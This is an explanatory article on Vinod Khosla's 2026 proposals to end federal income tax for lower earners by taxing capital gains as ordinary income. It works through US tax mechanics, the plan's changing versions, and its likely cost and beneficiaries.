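# Vinod Khosla's proposal to exempt 125 million Americans from income tax

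## How does the United States tax wages and investment gains?

In February 2026 Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early backer of the AI company OpenAI, proposed that the United States stop collecting federal income tax from its bottom 125 million taxpayers. The government would recover most of the lost revenue by taxing capital gains, which are profits from selling assets such as stocks, at the same rates as wages. In posts on X quoted by TechSpot, Khosla argued that AI will sharply reduce labour's share of the economy relative to capital's.

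The federal government taxes both wages and capital gains as income, but it taxes long-term gains at lower rates. It also collects payroll tax on wages, but not on gains. Most states also tax income, but the figures below exclude state taxes.

### Income tax on wages

A single person or a married couple normally files one tax return a year. Tax statisticians call the people on that return and their dependants a tax unit, so a count of "taxpayers" is often a count of returns rather than individuals.

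The filer first adds up the year's income, including wages, interest, business profits and gains. The filer then subtracts a few permitted items, such as some student loan interest, to get adjusted gross income, which the tax agency uses to sort returns in its statistics. Next, the filer subtracts the standard deduction, a flat amount that anyone may claim instead of listing deductible expenses. For 2026 it is $16,100 for a single person, $32,200 for a married couple filing jointly and $24,150 for a head of household (broadly, an unmarried person supporting a child or other relative). The remainder is taxable income.

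Seven rates apply to taxable income. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, published the inflation-adjusted thresholds for 2026 in *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025).

| Rate | Single person's taxable income | Married couple's taxable income |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | up to $12,400 | up to $24,800 |
| 12% | $12,400 to $50,400 | $24,800 to $100,800 |
| 22% | $50,400 to $105,700 | $100,800 to $211,400 |
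| 24% | $105,700 to $201,775 | $211,400 to $403,550 |
| 32% | $201,775 to $256,225 | $403,550 to $512,450 |
| 35% | $256,225 to $640,600 | $512,450 to $768,700 |
| 37% | above $640,600 | above $768,700 |

Each rate applies only to the income inside its bracket. Khosla wants nobody who earns less than $100,000 to pay income tax, according to remarks that Fortune (2026) reported. A single person with a wage of $100,000 has $83,900 of taxable income after the standard deduction. The first $12,400 is taxed at 10 percent ($1,240), the next $38,000 at 12 percent ($4,560), and the last $33,500 at 22 percent ($7,370). The total is $13,170, about 13 percent of the wage, even though this person is in the 22 percent bracket. Income taxed at these rates is called ordinary income.

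The last step in calculating income tax is to subtract credits. A deduction reduces taxable income, whereas a credit reduces the tax itself, dollar for dollar. The child tax credit is worth up to $2,200 per child in 2026. The earned income credit, which supplements low wages, reaches $4,427 for a worker with one child and $8,231 for a worker with three or more, but only $664 for a worker with none. The earned income credit is refundable, which means the government pays out any amount that exceeds the tax due. Up to $1,700 of the child tax credit is also refundable.

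The income tax is therefore negative for some families. A single parent of one young child who earns $22,000 has no taxable income after the head-of-household deduction. That parent can claim the full earned income credit and the full refundable part of the child credit, and would receive $6,127 from the IRS. An exemption from income tax would not help this household, and would hurt it if it eliminated the credits.

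The dollar amounts change every year. For 2027, the standard deduction for a single person and the bracket thresholds both rise, the deduction to $16,600, but there are still seven brackets (Higham, 2026, *IRS unveils 2027 tax changes*, Newsweek). The examples here use 2026 figures.

### Payroll tax

Payroll tax pays for Social Security, the public pension and disability scheme, and for part of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. It has no brackets like those of the income tax and no standard deduction, so a worker owes it from the first dollar of wages.

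Employees pay 6.2 percent of their wages for Social Security, up to a ceiling that the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* lists as $184,500 for 2026. The most an employee can pay for Social Security that year is therefore $11,439. Employees also pay 1.45 percent for Medicare, with no ceiling. Employers match both amounts, and self-employed people pay both the employee and employer shares. High earners owe a further 0.9 percent on wages above $200,000, a surcharge also described in EY's *Social Security wage base to increase in 2026* (2025), and employers do not match it.

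Workers with the lowest wages owe more in payroll tax than in income tax. A single worker without children who earns $20,000 has $3,900 of taxable income and owes $390 in income tax before credits, plus $1,530 in payroll tax. On the $100,000 wage, income tax is the larger of the two, at $13,170 compared with $7,650 in payroll tax. Abolishing only the income tax would leave both workers' payroll taxes unchanged.

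### Capital gains

A capital gain is the difference between what an owner receives for an asset and the asset's basis, which is generally what the owner paid for it. The IRS's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses* counts almost everything a person owns for personal or investment use as a capital asset, including homes, furniture, shares and bonds.

With few exceptions, the United States taxes an investment gain only when the investor sells the asset. Suppose an investor buys shares for $10,000 and they rise to $50,000. The investor owes no tax on the $40,000 gain while it is unrealised. Selling the shares realises the gain, and the investor must report it on that year's tax return. Investors can therefore choose the year in which they sell, or choose not to sell, while wage earners have little control over when they receive their income.

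How long the investor held the asset decides the rate. A gain on something held for one year or less is short-term, and the IRS taxes it as ordinary income. A gain on something held for longer is long-term and qualifies for the preferential rates of 0, 15 and 20 percent, which also cover most dividends from American companies. For 2026 the thresholds, again in taxable income, are these:

| Rate on long-term gains | Single person | Married couple filing jointly |
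|---|---|---|
| 0% | up to $49,450 | up to $98,900 |
| 15% | $49,450 to $545,500 | $98,900 to $613,700 |
| 20% | above $545,500 | above $613,700 |

Investors can subtract their losses from their gains, and if their losses exceed their gains, they can deduct up to $3,000 of the excess from other income and carry the rest forward to later years. A few kinds of assets have their own tax rates, including art and coins, for which the maximum is 28 percent.

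The IRS counts gains on top of other income to determine their tax rate. If the single person with the $100,000 wage also makes a long-term gain of $10,000, the gain falls between $83,900 and $93,900 of taxable income and is taxed at 15 percent, or $1,500. If the person had sold within a year of buying, the gain would have been taxed at 22 percent, or $2,200.

A single person whose only income is long-term gains could realise $65,550 in 2026 and owe no federal income tax, because the standard deduction covers part of the gains and the zero-rate bracket covers the rest. On a wage of $65,550, the same person would owe $5,686 in income tax and about $5,015 in payroll tax.

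Investors with higher incomes also owe the net investment income tax, which since 2013 has added 3.8 percent on interest, dividends, rents and capital gains. According to IRS guidance, it applies to the smaller of a person's net investment income and the amount by which their income exceeds $200,000 ($250,000 for a married couple filing jointly). Wages do not count as investment income, so no dollar is subject to both this tax and the Medicare surcharge on wages. The tax brings the top federal rate on a long-term gain to 23.8 percent in most cases.

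Gains that an owner never realises can escape income tax for good. When someone dies, the basis of their assets resets to the market value that day, a rule known as step-up in basis. If the investor in the earlier example dies holding the $50,000 of shares, and an heir sells them for $52,000, the heir owes tax on $2,000. Nobody pays income tax on the $40,000 gain from before the investor's death. Estate tax is separate, and each estate has a $15 million exclusion in 2026.

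### A million dollars in wages and a million in gains

Two single people each make $1 million in 2026 and have no other income. One earns it in wages, and the other makes it as profit from selling shares held for more than a year. Both claim the standard deduction, so each has taxable income of $983,900.

The employee owes $192,979 on the first $640,600 of taxable income. The remaining $343,300 is taxed at 37 percent, which adds $127,021 and brings the income tax to $320,000. The employee also pays payroll taxes of $11,439 for Social Security (the maximum), $14,500 for ordinary Medicare tax, and $7,200 for the surcharge on the $800,000 above the threshold.

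The investor owes nothing on the first $49,450 of taxable income, $74,408 on the portion taxed at 15 percent, and $87,680 on the last $438,400, which is taxed at 20 percent, for a total of $162,088. The net investment income tax applies to the $800,000 above the threshold and adds $30,400.

The alternative minimum tax adds a small amount to the investor's bill. It is a second way of calculating income tax, with fewer deductions, and a taxpayer whose bill is higher under it pays the difference. Gains keep their preferential rates under it, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 556, Alternative Minimum Tax*, but IRS instructions do not allow the standard deduction. The second calculation has a large exemption of its own, which shrinks as income rises and reaches zero for a single person at $680,200. The investor therefore owes an extra $3,220, which is 20 percent of the $16,100 standard deduction.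 The employee owes nothing extra because the second calculation gives about $275,000, less than the ordinary bill.

| | $1 million of wages | $1 million of long-term gain |
|---|---|---|
| Regular income tax | $320,000 | $162,088 |
| Alternative minimum tax | $0 | $3,220 |
| Social Security tax | $11,439 | $0 |
| Medicare tax, with surcharge | $21,700 | $0 |
| Net investment income tax | $0 | $30,400 |
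| **Total** | **$353,139** | **$195,708** |

The employee pays about 35 percent of the $1 million in tax and the investor just under 20 percent, a difference of roughly $157,000. The employer pays another $25,939 in payroll tax, which is not included in the table.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the rate schedules, since the investor's 3.8 percent tax is close to the employee's payroll tax. If Congress taxed the gain as ordinary income and kept the 3.8 percent tax, the investor would owe about $350,400, within $3,000 of the employee's bill. This change would nearly close the gap here because the investor chose to sell. An investor who kept shares that had risen by the same amount would owe nothing under either schedule.

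### Why gains have lower rates

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 eliminated the gap by taxing capital gains at ordinary rates, which raised the top rate on them from 20 to 28 percent, according to *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Later legislation reopened the gap, and the present structure of 0, 15 and 20 percent rates dates from 2013.

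Supporters of lower rates on investment gains usually argue first that taxing gains reduces the return on saving, and they expect people to save and invest more if the government takes less of that return. They also argue that the same corporate profit is taxed twice. A corporation that earns $100 of profit owes $21 in federal corporate tax, so only the remaining $79 can add to the value of its shares, and the government taxes that value again when a shareholder sells. *Tax Capital Gains and Dividends at Ordinary Income Tax Rates*, from the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, explains the separate rates partly as an offset to this double taxation.

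Inflation is another reason to tax investment gains at a lower rate. If an investor buys an asset for $10,000 and sells it for $15,000 after consumer prices have risen by 30 percent, $3,000 of the $5,000 gain only keeps pace with prices, yet the investor owes tax on all of it. A lower rate is a rough allowance for this. Indexing would be more exact, because the owner would raise the purchase price in line with inflation before calculating the gain. *White House again considers indexing capital gains for inflation* (Datoc, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner on 2 December 2026, reported that the Trump administration had taken up the idea again.

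The remaining argument is about lock-in. Because the tax is due only when an asset is sold, an owner with a large gain has a reason to keep the asset even when a better investment is available. Step-up in basis strengthens that reason for anyone who expects to leave the asset to heirs. A higher tax rate also increases the amount an owner saves by not selling.

### Static and behavioural estimates

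Lock-in also makes it hard to predict how much revenue a higher rate on gains would raise. A static estimate assumes that investors won't change their behaviour, while a behavioural estimate allows for a response. In a hypothetical case where investors realise $1 trillion of gains a year and the rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, the static estimate is an extra $100 billion. If they respond by realising only $750 billion, revenue rises from $200 billion to $225 billion, an increase of $25 billion. A moderate fall in sales can remove most of the expected revenue because the government loses the original 20 percent as well as the extra 10 percent on every gain that investors decide not to realise.

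Real estimates diverge in the same way. In 2010 the Obama administration estimated that letting an earlier cut in gains rates expire would raise $16 billion in 2019. The Congressional Research Service applied the difference in rates to the gains then forecast for that year and got $40 billion. It attributes most of the discrepancy to assumptions about behaviour. Some forecasters, including the Tax Foundation, also publish dynamic estimates, which account for a tax change's effect on the size of the economy.

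A tax plan is revenue-neutral if it leaves the government's total revenue unchanged. Khosla called his plan revenue-neutral in February. A plan that raises rates on gains can be revenue-neutral on a static estimate, which assumes taxpayers don't change their behaviour, and still lose a good deal of money on an estimate that accounts for those changes.

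## What did Khosla propose, and how did the plan change during 2026?

Between February and June 2026, Khosla cut the number of people who would stop paying income tax from 125 million to about 75 million and gave workers displaced by AI first claim on the plan's revenue. He also added a tax on AI computing, near-free expert services and a sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund). In every version, most of the revenue would come from taxing capital gains as ordinary income.

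### Khosla's background and interests

Khosla moved to the United States from India in 1976. He co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and later joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, where his investment in Juniper Networks returned 2,500 times its cost. He now runs his own firm, Khosla Ventures. It was the first institutional investor in OpenAI, investing $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Lichtenberg's *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (2026). In a March interview transcribed in Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), Khosla said the stake was twice as large as any initial investment he had made in 40 years. He sent his own investors a letter apologizing for it.

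His fortune was $11.5 billion that month (Munis, 2026, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*). Venture capitalists earn much of their money as capital gains. They own shares in start-ups and take a portion of the profit when their funds sell a holding. That portion is generally taxed as a long-term gain if the fund held the shares for more than three years. Khosla's plan would therefore raise his own taxes (Gioino, 2026, *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax*). On a gain of $100 million, the federal tax would rise from about $23.8 million to about $40.8 million if Congress kept the 3.8 percent net investment income tax.

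He would owe that only on assets he sold. In the March interview he opposed California's proposed one-time 5 percent tax on the assets of residents worth more than $1 billion, which would take about $575 million from a fortune of $11.5 billion whether or not the owner sold anything. He objected that the one-time tax would drive away rich residents and permanently shrink the state's tax base. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Silicon Valley legend Vinod Khosla has ‘no plans to leave California’*, reported that he preferred a change in federal tax, which people cannot escape by moving to another state.

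Khosla also has a financial interest in public acceptance of AI. Munis reported that Khosla called politics the biggest danger to AI adoption at a conference in March. He has presented the tax plan as an answer to voters' fear of losing their jobs. If the plan reduced opposition to AI, his holdings in AI companies could gain more in value than he lost in tax.

### Ideas from before 2026

Before he turned to income tax, Khosla suggested other ways of sharing the income from AI. In 2024 he argued for a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Fortune (2024) reported that he imagined people working one day a week, doing only the fifth of today's work they might still need or want to do. In 2025 he suggested that the public own a 10 percent stake in listed companies.

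He also expected AI to make many services very cheap. In an earlier interview with The Wall Street Journal, excerpted on Khosla Ventures' *Thought Provoking* page, he predicted that the expertise of doctors, engineers and teachers would become nearly free, and that society could then afford a stronger safety net. Khosla returned to both public ownership and cheap expertise in the June version of the tax plan.

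### February: 125 million taxpayers

Khosla's plan began on 16 February 2026, when he wrote on X that labour's share of the economy would fall sharply and asked whether the government should tax capital gains as ordinary income. City AM's *OpenAI investor calls for tax overhaul as AI reshapes jobs market* quotes him as adding that people with incomes above $10 million a year pay 40 percent of capital gains taxes.

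The exemption came the next day. In a second post, which TechSpot reproduced, he wrote that the government "could easily eliminate bottom 125 million taxpayers from the tax rolls" and stay revenue-neutral. Equal rates on gains would pay for this, together with "a few other tweaks". The tweaks included ending three tax breaks:

- Loss carryovers from one tax year to later ones.
- Master limited partnerships, or MLPs, which are businesses, mostly in oil and gas, whose units trade on a stock exchange but which generally pay no corporate income tax.
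- Tax-free borrowing against assets that have risen in value. A loan is not income, so an owner can raise cash from a gain without selling the asset and paying tax on it.

TechSpot compared the 125 million with roughly 160 million taxpayers and concluded that about 80 percent of them would no longer pay income tax. Khosla did not give an income threshold or a start date in his posts.

### March: nobody below $100,000

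In a Fortune interview published in the first week of March, Khosla said he hoped the next presidential campaign would adopt the slogan "Nobody pays income tax below $100,000 a year, starting 2030". He said that taxing capital gains at the same rates as ordinary income would cover the shortfall and make the change "tax neutral". He estimated that roughly 123 million people would benefit.

Khosla did not say what would happen to people earning just over $100,000. The exemption could apply to everyone's first $100,000, which would also cut taxes for the rich, or it could disappear entirely once income reached $100,000. In the second case, a single worker whose wage rose from $99,999 to $101,000 would go from owing no income tax to owing $13,390 at 2026 rates. His figure of 125 million fits the second reading better because it counts only people below the threshold.

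He was also imprecise about the other half of the plan, the tax on capital gains. At one point he proposed to abolish the separate treatment of gains, and at another he said the government could have "doubled capital gains tax or made it all uniform". Doubling the tax and making it uniform are different policies. Doubling the top preferential rate of 20 percent would give 40 percent, which is above the top rate on wages. An investor who pays 15 percent on gains and 24 percent on ordinary income would pay 30 percent on gains if the rate were doubled, but 24 percent if gains were taxed as ordinary income.

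The February list of tax breaks did not come up in the interview. Lichtenberg nevertheless wrote that the proposal was aimed at "buy, borrow, die", a strategy in which rich people buy assets, live on loans secured against them, and leave them to heirs who benefit from step-up in basis. Equal rates alone would not stop this, because they apply only when an owner sells. A higher rate would make the strategy more attractive unless Congress also taxed the loans or ended step-up, and Khosla proposed neither in the interview.

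The tax plan was one of several options Khosla was considering. He also mentioned a national wealth fund like those of Norway and Alaska, a universal basic income, near-free public services, and AI and robot taxes that others had suggested. He called them "raw ideas" with plenty of flaws, and said he was writing a policy document.

On 24 March he repeated the offer at the Hill and Valley Forum, a conference in Washington for policymakers and technology executives. Munis quoted him saying equal rates could take "125 million people off the tax roll", because anyone making $100,000 or less would pay no taxes. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat on the same panel, did not take up the idea, replying that Congress is "a little better at the near term". Khosla also told the Financial Times that AI's disruption of work would be the biggest issue of the 2028 presidential election, according to City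 AM, which describes him as a long-time Democratic donor.

OpenAI published a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, on 6 April. The company proposed to shift taxes from wages towards corporate income and capital gains, to consider levies on automated labour, and to create a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to finance. The headline of *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the same remedy, no income tax for most Americans, to Khosla and OpenAI's chief executive, but the article describes no such exemption in OpenAI's paper. Khosla and OpenAI did agree on taxing capital more heavily. Khosla had already raised the wealth fund and the robot tax in March, so he may not have taken them from OpenAI when he included them in his June plan.

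### June: displaced workers first

The June version is far more detailed. Khosla published it as a Financial Times op-ed, *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026), and offered it as a platform for a 2028 presidential candidate.

**Capital gains.** After 2028 the government would tax gains as ordinary income and apparently end loss carryforwards, which Khosla singles out as protection that asset owners do not need. The plan omits MLPs and borrowing, which were both on his February list. He would keep exemptions for gains on a main home, up to a limit, and on genuine family farms, and says openly that homeowners and farm families are important voters to win over. He expects these changes to raise about $400 billion a year but does not explain how he arrived at that figure, which later sections test.

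**Payments to workers.** The $400 billion would go first to people whose jobs AI has affected, to replace a share of their lost income. Khosla does not say how large the share would be, how long the payments would last, or how officials would decide whether AI caused the loss.

**Income tax refunds.** Any money left over would refund the federal income tax of roughly 75 million Americans who earn under $75,000. Khosla says they pay about $75 billion, or an average of $1,000 each. By his figures, the government could spend up to $325 billion a year on displaced workers and still refund everyone in full. If it spent more, the refunds would shrink, and they would reach zero if it spent the whole $400 billion on those workers. If AI destroyed many jobs, people still working could lose their tax cut.

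After 2030, Khosla would add what he calls "token taxes" of 20 percent on AI computing and on revenue from robots that replace workers. AI companies usually meter and price the use of their models by the token, a unit of text, though the phrase could also mean a nominal tax. He does not specify whether the AI company, the data centre's owner or the customer would pay. He expects the taxes to raise $150 billion to $200 billion a year within five years, which would require $750 billion to $1 trillion in taxable revenue. The money would go first to the unemployed and later to a wider group.

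**Near-free expertise.** Also after 2030, a federal programme would use AI to give everyone medical and mental health care, personal tutors and legal aid. Khosla puts the cost at a few dollars per citizen and predicts that savings elsewhere would more than cover it.

Khosla thinks that if AI disrupts work severely, the plan could bring in close to $1 trillion a year by the late 2030s and provide the seed money for a sovereign wealth fund that owns stakes in AI companies. His estimates for gains and the compute levy total $550 billion to $600 billion. The rest would have to come from growth in those two sources or from a tax he does not name.

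The June version of Khosla's plan was no longer revenue-neutral, though he still called it that. In February and March, he planned to return the new revenue as a tax cut. The June version would raise $400 billion a year and refund at most $75 billion in income tax, leaving the government with at least $325 billion more in annual revenue. He would spend that money on displaced workers, so the plan might not increase the deficit, but it would increase both taxes and spending.

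The new threshold matters most to workers who earn between $75,000 and $100,000. A single person who earns $90,000 owes $10,970 in income tax at 2026 rates. The March plan would have cancelled that bill, and the June plan would leave it unchanged. Someone who earns $60,000 and owes $5,020 would have paid nothing under the March plan, but under the June plan would get the $5,020 back only if enough money remained.

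| | X posts, 16–17 February | Fortune interview, early March | Hill and Valley Forum, 24 March | Financial Times op-ed, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income threshold** | None given | Below $100,000 | $100,000 or less | Under $75,000 |
| **Headcount** | 125 million "taxpayers" | About 123 million "people" | 125 million "people" | About 75 million "Americans" |
| **Start date** | None given | 2030 | 2030 | After 2028; compute levy and services after 2030 |
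| **Funding** | Equal rates on gains, fewer tax breaks | Equal rates on gains | Equal rates on gains | Equal rates on gains, then a 20 percent compute levy |
| **First claim on the money** | Income tax exemption | Income tax exemption | Income tax exemption | Workers affected by AI |

### After the June op-ed

In early July, Khosla argued for equal rates again in a video interview with The Wall Street Journal, *Tech Billionaire Vinod Khosla Wants to Pay More Taxes*. Capital Brief, an Australian business publication, reported that he said low rates on gains made sense when investment was scarce, but that the country now needs to "tilt the seesaw towards labour". In those remarks, he discussed only the tax increase and didn't mention an exemption or a new threshold.

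Khosla made a similar case in *Refounding America*, an op-ed for the technology news site The Information. He opens by claiming that major technological revolutions should force a renegotiation of society's basic economic contract, and he uses nearly the same wording near the start of the Financial Times piece. The two op-eds may have developed from the policy document he mentioned in March.

### Taxpayers, people and voters

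Khosla has used "taxpayers", "people" and "Americans" for what seems to be the same kind of count, and some reporters have changed his wording. Lichtenberg, reporting on the interview, changed "123 million people" to "123 million Americans". The difference matters because a married couple with two children are four people but usually file one tax return. If Khosla's 123 million are returns, the exemption would cover many more than 123 million people.

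Khosla has not said whether the $100,000 threshold applies to each person or each tax return, which also determines who qualifies. Suppose each spouse in that couple earns $60,000. Their joint return shows $120,000, and they owe $10,040 before credits at 2026 rates. They would save all of it if the threshold applied to each person, but nothing if it applied to each return.

In June Khosla matched the 75 million people who would receive a refund to the roughly 75 million who voted for Donald Trump. The comparison works as a political slogan, but many people who earn under $75,000 voted for someone else or did not vote, and many Trump voters earn more. Khosla may also have changed whom he counted. In March he included everyone who makes less than $100,000, even people who already owe no income tax. In June he described people who earn under $75,000 and pay tax, so part of the drop from 123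 million to 75 million could come from leaving out those who owe nothing.

He has been just as inconsistent about which taxes he would eliminate. In the Fortune interview he promised that nobody below the threshold would pay income tax, and moments later said "you make all taxes go away for them". At the Hill and Valley Forum he again said they would not pay "any taxes". Taken literally, these statements include payroll tax, but nothing else he has said about the plan supports that reading, and in June he wrote specifically of federal income tax.

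## Who would stop paying income tax, and what would it cost?

If nobody with an income below $100,000 had paid income tax in 2022, the government would have lost about $277 billion. That is 13 percent of what the tax raised, although three-quarters of all returns fall below the threshold. The exemption would have cut the tax on between 72 million and 87 million returns, and people filing the other returns below the threshold already owed nothing. These figures assume no relief for people with incomes above $100,000. If they also paid no tax on their first $100,000, the cost would rise to roughly $815 billion a year.

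### Tax paid below $100,000

The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Burden* (2026), part of the government's annual financial report, sorts the returns for 2022 by adjusted gross income.

| Adjusted gross income | Returns | Income tax paid | Average per return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $15,000 | 29.8 million | $0.4 billion | $13 |
| $15,000 to $30,000 | 25.1 million | $11.9 billion | $475 |
| $30,000 to $50,000 | 29.0 million | $51.6 billion | $1,779 |
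| $50,000 to $100,000 | 39.0 million | $213.2 billion | $5,468 |
| **All under $100,000** | **123.0 million** | **$277.1 billion** | **$2,254** |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 25.9 million | $397.8 billion | $15,365 |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 10.0 million | $483.1 billion | $48,219 |
| $500,000 or more | 2.5 million | $982.0 billion | $396,127 |
| **All returns** | **161.3 million** | **$2,139.9 billion** | **$13,264** |

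Most of the benefit would go to the upper end of the exempt group. Returns with incomes between $50,000 and $100,000 make up about a third of those below the threshold but account for 77 percent of the tax that Khosla's proposal would cancel. The 55 million returns below $30,000 account for about $12 billion of it.

Figures for 2023 are similar. *Who Pays Income Taxes?* (Brady, 2026), a National Taxpayers Union Foundation report, found that the top quarter of filers, those with incomes of at least $105,604, paid 86.3 percent of all income tax. Everyone else paid 13.7 percent, or about $294 billion. Some of that came from people with incomes between $100,000 and $105,604, so those below $100,000 paid a little less.

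The cost today is probably higher, because total income tax has grown to about $2.6 trillion a year. If people below $100,000 still pay 13 percent of it, the exemption would cost about $340 billion. This is probably too high, because wages have risen and some people who were below $100,000 now earn more. Khosla has not said whether the threshold would rise with inflation. If it stayed fixed and prices rose by 3 percent a year, $100,000 in 2030 would be worth about $89,000 in 2026 money.

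### How many people would gain

The figure of 123 million people that Khosla gave Fortune in March is almost certainly a count of tax returns. The Treasury's four lowest income groups add up to 122.95 million returns. His other figure, 125 million, is probably the same count rounded up.

Many of these filers would save nothing because they already owe no income tax. The Treasury labels its column "taxable returns", but the total includes every return filed for the year, even those with no tax due. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *New IRS Data Shows 31% of Tax Filers Owed No Federal Income*, no income tax was due on about 50.7 million of the 161.3 million returns for 2022.

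If all 50.7 million returns that owed no income tax had incomes below $100,000, then 72 million of the 123 million returns below that level owed tax that Khosla's proposal would cancel. The true number is higher, because some people with larger incomes also owe nothing. Brady reports that 70 percent of the non-paying returns for 2023 had incomes of $50,000 or less. If the same was true in 2022, at least 35 million returns below $100,000 owed nothing, so at most about 87 million would get a tax cut. The proposal would therefore cut taxes for between 59 and 71 percent of the 123 million returns.

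The Tax Policy Center's *Who Will Pay No Federal Individual Income Tax in 2025?* gives a much larger number of non-payers, about 76 million tax units, or 40 percent of the total. *New Estimates Of How Many Households Pay No Federal Income Tax* explains that the centre, a Washington research group, includes people who do not file a return. Most of them have too little income to owe anything. The centre's percentages imply a total of about 190 million tax units, nearly 30 million more than the number of returns.

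On that wider count, the bottom 125 million tax units would include most of the 76 million that owe nothing, and as few as 49 million would gain. Given the match with the Treasury's table, the range of 72 million to 87 million is more likely to reflect what Khosla meant. On either count, tens of millions of the people he would take "off the tax roll" already pay no income tax.

People who pay no income tax are not all poor. The Tax Policy Center estimates that about 70 percent of them have incomes below $75,000, using a broad measure that includes government benefits and employer-provided insurance. Many are retired or have children. Nearly 7 percent of households in the top tenth by income owe nothing, often because they have large deductions, business losses, or income the government does not tax.

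### Two estimates that miss

Gioino, reporting in Fortune on Khosla's March interview, estimated that households below $100,000 pay "at most $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion" in federal income tax. The Treasury's figure is $277 billion. Gioino started from total income tax of $2.6 trillion and wrote that the IRS does not separately report the breakdown by income, but it does. By that estimate, these households would pay 38 to 54 percent of the tax, while their actual share is about 13 percent. Khosla's exemption would therefore cost far less than the estimate suggests.

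In a June op-ed in the Financial Times, Khosla wrote that the roughly 75 million Americans who earn under $75,000 pay about $75 billion in income tax. They actually pay about twice that.

The Treasury does not divide the $50,000 to $100,000 group at $75,000, so the tax paid by people with incomes between $50,000 and $75,000 has to be estimated. They filed 15.69 percent of returns in the IRS counts for spring 2024 that Financial Planning published. Applying that share to a full year, and checking it against the average income in the Treasury's table, suggests about 24 million returns with an average income near $62,000. People with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000 pay 4.5 percent of their income in tax, and people with incomes of $50,000 to $100,000 pay 7.7 percent. The rate for the $50,000 to $75,000 group should be between the two, which puts its tax at $67 billion to $115 billion. Adding the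 $64 billion from everyone below $50,000 gives a total of $131 billion to $179 billion. The middle of that range, about $150 billion, is a reasonable estimate.

Khosla may have used figures for the bottom half of filers. The Tax Foundation lists 76.5 million returns in that half for 2023, with an average tax of $913, or about $70 billion in all. Those numbers are very close to his 75 million people, $75 billion and average of $1,000. But the bottom half ends at an income of $53,801. If his $75 billion covered everyone under $75,000, the millions of filers between $53,801 and $75,000 would pay only about $5 billion in total. About one million single workers with wages of $60,000 would owe that much by themselves, at $5,020 each.

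With this error corrected, refunding everyone with income under $75,000 would take about $150 billion of the June plan's $400 billion. That would leave $250 billion for displaced workers, instead of the $325 billion based on Khosla's figures.

When Khosla lowered the threshold from $100,000 to $75,000, he cut the cost of his March exemption by nearly half. About 108 million returns are below $75,000, so the change excludes only about 15 million, but the people who file them pay around $125 billion in income tax.

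### Three ways to exempt income below $100,000

Khosla has left open what would happen to someone who earns $100,001. Congress could:

- charge that person the full tax, which creates a cliff;
- restore the tax gradually as income rises, which is called a phase-out;
- let everyone, at any income, deduct $100,000.

Khosla's remarks at the Hill and Valley Forum fit the cliff best.

The table below applies each design to people whose only income is wages, at 2026 rates. The phase-out is hypothetical and restores the tax in a straight line between $100,000 and $150,000. The deduction replaces the standard deduction and is $100,000 per return, for couples as well as single people. The table leaves out payments from refundable credits.

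| Income tax owed | Present law | Cliff | Phase-out | $100,000 deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, $60,000 | $5,020 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Single, $99,999 | $13,170 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Single, $100,001 | $13,170 | $13,170 | under $1 | under $1 |
| Single, $200,000 | $36,734 | $36,734 | $36,734 | $16,712 |
| Couple with two children, $100,000 | $3,240 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Yearly cost, on 2022 returns** | | **$277 billion** | **about $360 billion** | **about $815 billion** |

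The couple gains much less than a single person on the same income. Their standard deduction is twice as large, and most of their taxable income falls in the 12 percent bracket, so they owe $7,640 before credits. Two child tax credits of $2,200 each bring that down to $3,240.

The exemption would create a cliff at $100,000. A single worker whose wage rose from $99,999 to $100,001 would earn $2 more and owe $13,170 more in income tax. The worker would need a wage of about $118,700 to take home as much after income and payroll tax as at $99,999. For the couple with two children, the tax increase would be $3,240, which is easier to make up.

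Workers earning just over $100,000 would have a strong reason to get under that line. If Congress used adjusted gross income as the test, someone with a wage of $105,000 could put $5,001 into a traditional workplace retirement plan, since those contributions do not count as income until retirement. Their income would fall to $99,999, saving them $14,270 in tax. The 2026 limit on such contributions is $24,500 for most workers, so many people with wages up to about $124,000 could do the same. Others might ask an employer to delay a bonus until January. The $277 billion figure is a static estimate, meaning it assumes that nobody does any of this, so it is probably too low for an exemption that ends abruptly at $100,000.

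A single person with a wage of $150,000 owes $24,734 in income tax under present law. If the exemption phased out between $100,000 and $150,000, the tax would have to take 49 cents of each additional dollar in that range to climb from zero to that amount. Payroll tax would bring the total to 57 cents. A worker in that range would face a higher income tax rate on a raise than a millionaire, whose top rate is 37 percent.

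With a longer phase-out, the income tax would take less of each additional dollar, about 37 cents if the phase-out ended at $200,000. But more people would get part of the exemption, and the government would lose more revenue.

Even the shorter phase-out, from $100,000 to $150,000, would cost more than a sharp cutoff at $100,000. The Goodman Institute (2025), a think tank, estimated that ending income tax below $150,000 would reduce revenue by $477 billion. Subtracting the $277 billion from people below $100,000 leaves $200 billion from those between the two thresholds. A straight-line phase-out would forgive roughly two-fifths of that $200 billion, or $80 billion.

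**The deduction for everyone** would have no cliff and would not raise anyone's marginal rate, the rate on the next dollar earned. A single person who earns $100,001 would pay 10 percent on the last dollar. But people with higher incomes would get larger tax cuts. The single worker on $60,000 would save $5,020, the one on $200,000 would save $20,022, and someone with a wage of $1 million, $31,043.

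High earners save more because a deduction reduces the income taxed at their highest rate. A dollar of deduction saves 10 cents for someone in the lowest bracket and 37 cents for someone in the highest, according to Novak's *Deductions vs. Rate Caps* (2026), an analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model.

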